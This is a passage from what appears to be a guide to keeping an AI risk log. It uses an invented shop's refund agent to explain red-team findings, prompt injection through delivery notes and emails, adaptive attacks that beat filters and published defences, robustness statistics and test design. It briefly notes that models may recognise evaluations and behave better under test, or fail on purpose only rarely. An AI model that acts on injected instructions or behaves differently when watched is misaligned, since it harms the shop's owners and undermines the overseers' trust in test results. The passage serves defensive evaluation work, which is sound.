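The team sees the same counts as before (40, 25 and 15) and again estimates a total of 67 kinds of failure, but 50 kinds are missing from the lists instead of 17. The obvious failures turn up in both lists and make each list look more thorough than it is. This also happens if the team reads incident reports while building its threat model.

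The estimate can also be too high. If the threat model covers only attacks and most incidents are accidents, few kinds will appear in both lists, and the formula will give a huge total. Strict matching also inflates the estimate, which rises from 67 to 100 if the judges accept only 10 of the 15 matches.

Potts and colleagues made such an estimate for a London service that treats patients with a blood-thinning drug. Two groups of five staff, each using a different method, found 61 and 72 risks. With partial matches counted as half, the two lists contained about 110 different risks, and a small-sample version of the formula gave an estimated total of 190. The same people led both sessions, which may have made the lists more alike and the estimate too low.

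Both groups also largely missed poor communication with other health services, which earlier investigations had identified as a major problem. The diagram they worked from covered only their own service. An overlap estimate cannot count failures that are missing from both sources.

The method also needs two sources that were compiled independently. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates while building their registry, but they warn that duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed, because their sources overlap and aren't random samples. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. These counts add up to 93, so they include no overlap to use in the calculation.

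The shop can put the estimate and an explanation of how the team counted matches on the log's front page, as a warning that the list is incomplete. It shouldn't use the estimate to rate any particular risk.

### Whether to keep risks without precedent

Some of the missing failures will never have happened anywhere. A team can imagine any number of these, and people disagree about how many belong in the log.

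One way to limit the log is to keep only risks that academic research or industry cases support, as Khoo and colleagues suggest. Some rule is necessary because their framework's 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards allow 540 combinations. They call this rule a helpful criterion and leave the choice to each organisation.

Ziosi and colleagues explain why past cases are an unreliable guide. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that got the most attention instead of the most likely or most severe ones. They also can't contain events that haven't happened yet. The paper offers no method for finding such events and lists this as an open problem.

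The two positions overlap because Khoo and colleagues accept research as well as real cases. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes five kinds of attack that ATLAS doesn't list, including one that corrupts a computer's memory through its hardware. All five could stay in the log under Khoo and colleagues' rule. The positions differ mainly on risks that have neither a case nor a study behind them.

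For those risks, the rule works badly in the shop's example. If somebody had suggested in June that an empty database result might cause a double refund, the team might well have found no study or case of exactly that and deleted the idea. The agent went on to make that mistake 41 times. Keeping every idea would be no better, because the owner of a log with 540 entries would probably never have reached that one.

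How much a deletion matters depends on how much harm the first occurrence would do. The shop can afford to lose one coffee machine before it takes R-08 seriously, but a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon can't wait for the first case. A team should demand less precedent when the possible harm is more severe. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also cover reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk can be foreseeable before it has happened to anyone.

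Marking these risks is therefore better than deleting them. The team can label each one "no precedent found" and record when and where it searched. To keep the list manageable, the team can require a specific path through the current configuration for each risk, with every step checked. "The agent might turn against the shop" would fail that test, but the empty database result would pass. Specific risks with little impact can go on the separate list of dropped risks.

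R-08 shows why the mark needs some detail. EchoLeak is a precedent for the technique, but nobody has shown that it works through a delivery note at this shop, so the team writes "technique demonstrated, this path untried". An engineer could test the path in an afternoon by putting an instruction in a delivery note on a copy of the system.

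## Findings from red teams

In the invented shop, an engineer spends an afternoon testing R-08, the instruction hidden in a delivery note. She writes 30 notes that tell the agent, each in different words, to refund the order, and runs each note ten times on a copy of the system that can't make payments. The agent requests the refund in 12 of the 300 runs, which confirms that the attack can work, something the threat model alone could not show.

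In small-scale red teaming, one successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the number of successful attacks is much harder to interpret.

### Why a red team's success rate is not a failure rate

The agent mishandled the delivery note in 12 of the engineer's 300 runs, but this 4% rate doesn't show how often it mishandles customers' notes. Most customers write things like "leave it with the neighbour", while the engineer wrote only notes that she thought might make the agent fail. If she had spent the last hundred runs on her most effective note, the rate would have been much higher with the same agent.

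Success rates from large competitions also depend on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Both figures are correct, but a log entry that reads "success rate: 12.7%" is of little use without the denominator.

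Testers may also know more than real attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. A real attacker who can read the agent's reply and send a second email may succeed more often than that bound.

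Red teams are better than benchmarks at finding kinds of harm that nobody has measured yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can only measure harms already defined. Microsoft's red team once connected a language model to ordinary speech software to see whether the combination could run a scam by voice. The team produced a working demonstration but did not estimate how many people would fall for the scam. A demonstration like this can show researchers what to measure next.

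### People, programs and both

Human testers are slow and expensive, but inventive. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 1,500 hours of red teaming with two outside companies for a model that anyone can download.

A program can make far more attempts. It usually works in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the most promising attempts to propose new ones. The security company Gray Swan ran such a program, called Shade, against Beam with up to 200 attempts per scenario.

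Many exercises combine human and automated attacks. Reflection AI's staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, guided by a list of 19 attack families, and used programs to add variety in some areas. The safety team then checked the successes that the programs reported. This check matters because another model often judges whether an attack worked, and a program searching for a high score may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. The shop can check success more easily, since a refund request either reached the payment system or didn't.

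*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with a search program on the same selection of scenarios and defences. The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the humans succeeded in all of them. However, the human result combines the attempts of more than 500 participants in a competition, so it doesn't show that one person would beat the program. Attack programs and the models that drive them have probably improved since then.

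### Testing whole systems

If the engineer had pasted her notes into the model alone, she would have learned that it sometimes follows them, but not that the email filter never checks them. She might also have warned about a 5,000-euro refund that the payment system would reject.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend attacking the complete product. In one operation, Microsoft's team got an application to reveal its internal functions, used a hidden instruction to make it write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. The first step might have looked harmless to anyone who tested it alone. Testing the model separately is still useful because it can show which type of input is a weak point. In another case, the team found that a model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same requests appeared inside images.

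Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teams concentrate too much on flaws in models and should examine a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the shop, the question is whether the agent needs to issue refunds by itself, which attacking the model can't answer. Red teaming this broad, however, overlaps heavily with threat modelling, so a team with one free afternoon should probably leave the broad questions to the threat model and spend the time attacking the system.

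### How attempts add up

Small chances add up when an attacker can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 notes, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. A note picked at random works 1% of the time. Her chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 63% if she picks a note at random before each attempt, 1% if she picks one note at random and sends it every time, and 100% if she sends each note once.

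In the engineer's 300 attempts, the chance of success seems to have depended on the note. All 12 refund requests came from two of her 30 notes, nine from one and three from the other. A customer who found the more effective note would succeed about nine times in ten.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute's staff tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hiding instructions for five unwanted tasks in material the agent would read. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt and 80% of the time when the attacker had 25 attempts.

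If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly every task would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. One explanation for the lower average of 80% is that some tasks were more likely to succeed than others. For example, four tasks with a 71% chance each and a fifth that never succeeded would produce almost exactly these two averages.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe shows a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts to break Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 0.5% succeeded. If they had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 main scenarios, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose their scenarios, so uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

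For several models in that competition, the success rate also rose after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an attack they could reuse.

The log should therefore record both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Reflection AI reports both kinds of result for Beam. Attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions rarely worked, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Such figures are not yet standard. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one showed how the success rate rose as attempts increased from 1 to 200. It also cites a Promptfoo test of GPT-5.2 in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks could continue over several turns.

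### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing how the defence responds. CAISI measured how much difference this makes using AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks. The strongest existing attack in the collection succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks against the same model, using a random sample of the tasks in a simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside, so the result can't come from fitting the attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other settings, including a simulated bank.

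Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add reminders or markers to the model's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

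The filter results matter most to the shop because R-07 relies on a filter. The search program got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. It had an advantage over the shop's customers because it could see each filter's confidence that an input was an attack. Customers see only the agent's reply and whether the money arrives.

Keeping a defence's design secret may give only limited protection. One defence runs the model a second time on a different task and compares the actions it takes in each run. An attack program beat this defence 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with them.

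People disagree about how much such results should worry an ordinary company. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken rather than how much work it takes. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple methods, and recommend testing those first. They cite a study of web pages that evaded a detector of fake login pages, often through basic tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

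Simple attacks are the right place for the shop to start, because few thieves will spend weeks on a 200-euro refund. But one person's attack may work on many shops, and the thieves who copy it need no skill. The team can count the filter as protection against careless attackers but shouldn't assume it will stop a determined one.

### What a finding has to record

A red-team finding needs more detail than most evidence items, because somebody will later want to know whether the attack still works. The engineer's finding looks like this:

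| Field | E-13: instruction in a delivery note |
|---|---|
| Date of the observation | 2 December 2026 |
| Configuration | Copy of C-1, with the new check on second refunds; simulated payments |
| Attacker's access | A customer who can place orders, write delivery notes and send emails; the tester also knew what the filter scans |
| Attempts | 300 in one afternoon: 30 notes, ten runs each |
| Result and reproducibility | 12 refund requests, all from two notes (nine of ten runs and three of ten) |
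| Consequence | A refund of up to 200 euros while the customer keeps the goods; she can repeat it with a new order |
| Fix tried | Filter extended to delivery notes; it stopped both notes, but a reworded note got through on the 14th attempt |
| Known limits | One tester, one language, one follow-up email per order |
| Entries it bears on | R-08 |

The access field shows who could repeat the attack. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who can see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers. The shop's customers are in the last group. The engineer's knowledge of the filter gave her an advantage over customers, but not over the former employee in the threat model.

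Reproducibility matters because a successful attack may not work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even against the model on which they had originally worked. The original successes still count, because an attacker whose method works half the time may need only two attempts instead of one.

The log needs a separate field for the consequence of each attack because an average success rate doesn't show it. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than the 57% average, but it would do far more damage than the email.

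Majumdar and colleagues say that a team must track each finding, fix it according to its priority and check that the fix causes no new problems. Otherwise, they argue, red teaming becomes a performance. The shop's extended filter could cause a new problem if it blocks customers who ask the courier to "ignore the doorbell". The engineer should therefore test it with ordinary notes as well as hostile ones, and check that the agent still answers emails. Another model that Reflection AI tested, Nemotron 3 Ultra, rarely followed hidden instructions, partly because it often failed to act at all. In one set of tests, it completed only 22% of its tasks even when nobody attacked it.

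The reworded note shows why the person who made the fix should do more than replay the old attack. The filter recognised only two texts, and the agent still followed instructions in delivery notes. Keeping the notes out of the agent's prompt may be a better fix, since the agent doesn't need them to decide on a refund. The team hasn't tested this yet, so R-08 stays open.

### Results on current models

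The 2025 figures are now out of date, and CAISI measured its 81% on a model from 2024. Zou and colleagues also replayed the best attacks from their competition against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts the share approached 100% for most models.

The best models of 2026 do much better on those attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, puts the success rate against Claude Mythos Preview at 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero after 100 attempts, compared with about 18% for a single attempt against the earlier Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those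 of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. However, Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The near-zero result is real progress, but the attacks behind it date from spring 2025. An attacker who adapts to a new model may still get through, as happened with Beam. In Reflection AI's tests with one fixed hidden message, Beam followed the message in 3.1% of 949 cases and 3.6% of 560. Adding a short warning to the model's instructions cut those rates to 0.3% and zero. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, still succeeded in most of its scenarios. The comparison isn't exact, because Shade attacked Beam on different tasks and in different software. Shade had also been trained against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do even better.

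*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest adaptive search jailbroke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of them, as judged by a majority of three models. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. Both versions found that adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures and that fixed disguises hardly ever worked.

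The shop therefore can't copy either the 81% or the 0.1% into its log as the attack success rate for its own agent. It can use the newer results when it chooses a model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and were only weakly linked to general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

### Reports from outside researchers

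Some of the best findings will come from people the organisation has never hired. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need outsiders to find flaws. It proposes that researchers report flaws in a standard format, and that developers run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action. A shared system would send each report to everyone whose product might have the same flaw.

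The competition results support the last proposal. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A flaw in one company's best model may therefore be urgent for its competitors, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also suggests.

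Sharing red-team findings is risky because attackers can use the same reports that help competitors repair their models. The competition's organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and published only 95 attacks, which had worked against an open model but not against any of the closed ones.

A report from outside the shop will usually lack the configuration, because a customer can't see which model answered her. The shop has to fill in that field from its own logs, using the time of the email. It should also publish what researchers may do, for example test with their own orders if they return any money they receive. Without such a promise, a researcher reporting the delivery-note trick would have to confess to taking a refund she wasn't owed.

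### Failures that nobody thinks to look for

A red team can miss anything its members don't think of, so its findings depend on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups, including the largest, each came from a single person. Without those four people, hundreds of other participants might still have missed the attacks, and one engineer testing for an afternoon could easily miss them too.

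A search can still find things its designers did not foresee. The program that beat the two-run defence 76% of the time had no information about the defence and kept trying variations until some worked. People also notice odd behavior while looking for something else, if they have been told to record it.

Developers' own policies give little attention to finding unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which the study discusses under open-ended red teaming. The policies mostly covered categories chosen in advance, such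 as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for detecting others. A red teamer who found something outside those categories might have no clear way to get it added to the company's list of risks.

The study graded written promises, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement. But the gap they found is easy to close in a small log. The shop can reserve part of each exercise for testing without a target, and add a new entry for any surprising result, even one that fits no existing entry.

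Changing who does the testing also helps. Majumdar and colleagues note that most tests use only English and that most AI experts ignore insiders. The shop could ask one support worker to attack the agent in Polish and another to act like an impatient customer with no bad intentions.

The engineer's two successful notes are also worth keeping. The shop can rerun them as a fixed test after every change to the agent, but a pass will mean only that those two notes no longer work.

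## Results from robustness tests

Red teams change their methods as they learn, so a difference in results between two exercises may come from the testers rather than the system. A robustness test fixes the inputs, the configuration, the number of trials and the outcome to count before testing starts. If the team runs the same test on two versions of the agent, any difference in the count must come from the versions or from chance.

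### Altered inputs, fixed attacks and deliberate faults

In early December 2026, the fictional shop runs three tests on the copy of the agent that the engineer attacked. The copy includes the new check on second refunds, and its payments are simulated.

| Kind of test | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Takes 200 old emails about lost parcels and changes the dates, so that each parcel is only a few days late | The agent requests a refund for 38 |
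| Fixed attacks | Sends 300 emails, each with a different hidden instruction to issue a refund | The agent requests no refunds |
| Deliberate faults | Makes the database return an empty result for 100 orders the shop has already refunded | The agent requests 81 second refunds, and the payment system rejects them all |

The changed dates simulate the distribution shift that a postal strike would cause. The agent failed in 19% of cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 14% to 25%. The team opens entry R-11 for refunds on parcels that are merely late. Real strike emails may produce a different failure rate, since customers would probably mention the strike.

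Altered inputs can also contain noise, such as typing errors or a bad machine translation. These tests work best when the agent handles each email twice, once as the customer wrote it and once with the noise added. The team then counts the emails the agent gets right only in the original version, which separates the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the email.

Before introducing a deliberate fault, the team has to decide what the agent should do, because the agent can't answer correctly without the data. Here it should stop and pass the email to staff. Counting requests and payments separately shows that R-10 now depends on a single check in the payment system. Repeating the same fault more times would add little evidence about that check, because it is ordinary software and will probably treat the next identical request the same way. The team would learn more by testing a partial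 refund or two simultaneous requests.

### The upper limit after a clean result

None of the 300 hostile emails led to a refund request, but a rare failure can easily be absent from a sample of 300. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

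(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 trials shows no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one such test in twenty would still show no failures. The true rate may be far lower, because 1% is a limit and not an estimate.

If the agent handled all 300 ordinary emails in the shop's test correctly, the 1% limit would still allow 2,000 mistakes a month in 200,000 emails. To bring the limit down to one mistake a month, the shop would need about 600,000 trials without a mistake.

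The rule assumes that the trials are independent. The engineer's 300 runs in E-13 came from 30 delivery notes with ten runs each. If none had triggered a refund, and each note either always works or never works, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be 3/30, or about 10% of notes. The true limit is usually between 1% (3/300) and 10%, and writing new notes lowers it more reliably than rerunning old ones. A hostile email with only the customer's name changed is not a new trial either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

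The trials also have to be representative, meaning drawn from the population the claim is about, in roughly the proportions found there. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack's success rate, but only in that environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

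No sample of attacks stays representative for long, because adaptive attackers switch to attacks the test left out. The shop can claim a limit of 1% for emails like the 300 it tested, but not for whatever thieves send next year. Even that claim would no longer hold if engineers adjusted the filter until all 300 emails failed and then counted the same emails as a new test.

The team should also record which safeguard stopped each attack. The filter blocked 270 of the emails, and the model did not follow the hidden instructions in the other 30. The 1% limit therefore applies to the filter and model together. The limit for the model alone is about 10%, and it applies only to the kind of email that gets past the filter. The team has no evidence about how the model would respond to the other 270 emails if somebody switched the filter off.

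| Field | E-14: hidden instructions in emails |
|---|---|
| Date of the observation | 3 December 2026 |
| Configuration | Copy of C-1 with the new check on second refunds; filter on; simulated payments |
| Conditions | 300 different emails, one run each; 200 from public collections and 100 new |
| Outcome counted | A refund request that reaches the payment system |
| Result | 0 of 300; upper limit 1% for emails of this kind |
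| Where the attacks stopped | 270 at the filter, 30 at the model |
| Known limits | No attachments; the attacks did not adapt |
| Entries it bears on | R-07 |

The same calculation applies to published results. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still about 2.3% for scenarios of that kind.

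### Mathematical guarantees from randomised smoothing

For some systems, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Suppose the shop used one to decide whether a customer's photo shows a broken lamp or an intact one. A fraudster could alter the pixels in a photo of an intact lamp so slightly that a person would see no difference, but the classifier would label it "broken".

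Randomised smoothing makes this harder. The software creates many copies of the photo and adds random noise to every pixel, with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. The noise is much larger than the fraudster's alteration and drowns it out. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

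R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With those two probabilities and noise of 0.5, R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. So the fraudster could change one value by just under 0.64, or 100 values by just under 0.064 each, without changing the answer.

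The software can't calculate the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photo and accepted a 0.1% chance of stating a radius that was too large. Certifying one photo from ImageNet, a large public collection, took 110 seconds. If all *n* copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. When α is 0.05, this limit is about 1 − 3/n, by the same algebra as for a clean test.

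Randomised smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet at the time. One smoothed classifier labelled 67% of photos correctly. For 49% of photos, its label was both correct and guaranteed not to change under any alteration within a radius of 0.5. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the photos harder to recognise. When the researchers raised the noise from 0.25 to 1 to reach a radius of 3, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of photos had a correct label guaranteed at that radius.

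The guarantee covers only alterations up to size R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. If the classifier already mistakes an intact lamp for a broken one, small alterations won't correct it. Cropping a photo usually falls outside the guarantee because it changes many pixels by a lot. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a fraudster from sending a photo of somebody else's broken lamp.

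*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that certify regions allowing larger changes in some directions than in others, along with a series of negative results about the method. These versions still cover only limited numerical changes to an input, which suits the shop's emails poorly because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Such a guarantee would not show that the agent ignores hidden instructions, so the shop has to rely on tests.

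### Current scores under prompt injection

The best models of 2026 resist most of the attacks in public benchmarks. Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. The scenarios cover coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces. Attacks on Opus 5, which came out in July, succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

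In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The hidden attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as the direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. The shop should pay more attention to the result for hidden attacks, because strangers write the emails and delivery notes that its agent reads.

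The companies used different attacks in different settings, so these figures do not show that Opus 5 is 14 times as robust as GPT-6 Sol. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in June. Anthropic had reported results for four settings, while OpenAI had given a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta had used 97 tasks from AgentDojo.

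The same model can score very differently on different tests. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate for the same model was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The benchmark used attacks described as "very strong", whereas the competition's figure includes every failed attempt by participants.

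VentureBeat reports that, for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate with 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Safeguards that block attacks may also make a system worse at ordinary work. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. This is one more reason to test ordinary emails alongside hostile ones.

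### Old attacks and leaked tests

Attack sets become less useful as models improve. The benchmark with 1,130 attacks replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. When attacks almost never succeed against two models, the test can't show which is safer or whether a new safeguard helps.

A newer set of attacks may still find failures. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but even one working attack would show that the model was not immune, even though no attacks succeeded on other benchmarks.

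Developers can acknowledge when a test is no longer informative. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that Anthropic's policy associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. The shop's log should also allow results to be marked inconclusive.

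Published tests can also end up in a model's training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public material from the internet, and the model's knowledge extends to May 2026, so an attack set published before then could have been in the data. Learning to resist real attacks is useful in itself, but a model's good score on familiar attacks is weaker evidence that it will resist new ones. More training on attacks doesn't always help, and Zorz reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack.

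A model that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking the test. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 includes lists of blocked websites for two tests of knowledge and web research, presumably for this reason.

The simplest protection against a model having already seen the test material is to write some of it privately and report those results separately. In E-14, 100 of the 300 emails were new. The agent issued no refunds for any of the 300, which gives an upper limit of 1% on its refund rate, but the new emails alone give a limit of 3%. The team should use 3% if it suspects that the model has seen the public attacks.

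### Graders that make mistakes

In large tests, a program usually decides whether each trial failed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, used two automatic graders on the same runs. A language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a check based on fixed rules counted 15.4%.

The graders disagreed far more about ordinary work. When GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was not under attack, the language model grader marked 77.5% of its tasks as complete, but executable tests passed only 37.5%. Under attack, the language model grader's figure fell to 62.6%. The choice of grader therefore changed the score much more than the attacks did. Either grader can be wrong, because a fixed rule can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, and a language model may accept an agent's claim that it finished a task.

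Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader detects a share *s* of real failures, the upper limit becomes about

3 / (n × s)

For example, a grader that catches 80% of failures raises the limit for 300 clean trials from 1% to 1.25%. To estimate *s*, people have to check some of the trials that the grader passed, because checking only the reported failures will find false alarms but no misses. The shop can easily count refund requests, but it would need a more careful grader to decide whether a reply was misleading or rude.

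### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell tests from real use, so any score in the log may misrepresent how the model behaves once deployed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A larger sample can't fix this, because if the agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 clean trials will only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test conditions.

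A model that fails very rarely could also pass a finite test. If it did something harmful once in 10,000 emails, it would pass a test of 300 emails about 97% of the time, whether or not the behavior was deliberate. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 can intentionally take an action very rarely.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real emails, with personal details replaced, and by copying the delays and untidy records of the real database. It can then mix test emails with real ones and ask another model to tell them apart. If that model does clearly better than guessing, the shop's agent might also be able to tell them apart. Even if it does no better, the tests may still contain clues that the agent could use. The team should also compare the test results with what the agent does in real use. For example, if the agent refunds 5% of late parcels in tests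 and 15% in use, something is wrong with the tests, even if nobody can tell whether the model recognised them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A test that runs each input once doesn't show how likely each input is to cause a failure. Two delivery notes may both fail to trigger a refund, although one would succeed once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a particular query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. They use differences in this probability to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

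The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries from the same population as those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query.
3. Fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then for large *n*

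−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* come from the fit. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 notes. It finds that one note in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of triggering a refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The left side of the formula falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which means that it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in *n*. Continuing the pattern gives 3.1 for the worst note in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000. These correspond to chances of about 5% and 13%. (The real method would use ten points, not two.)

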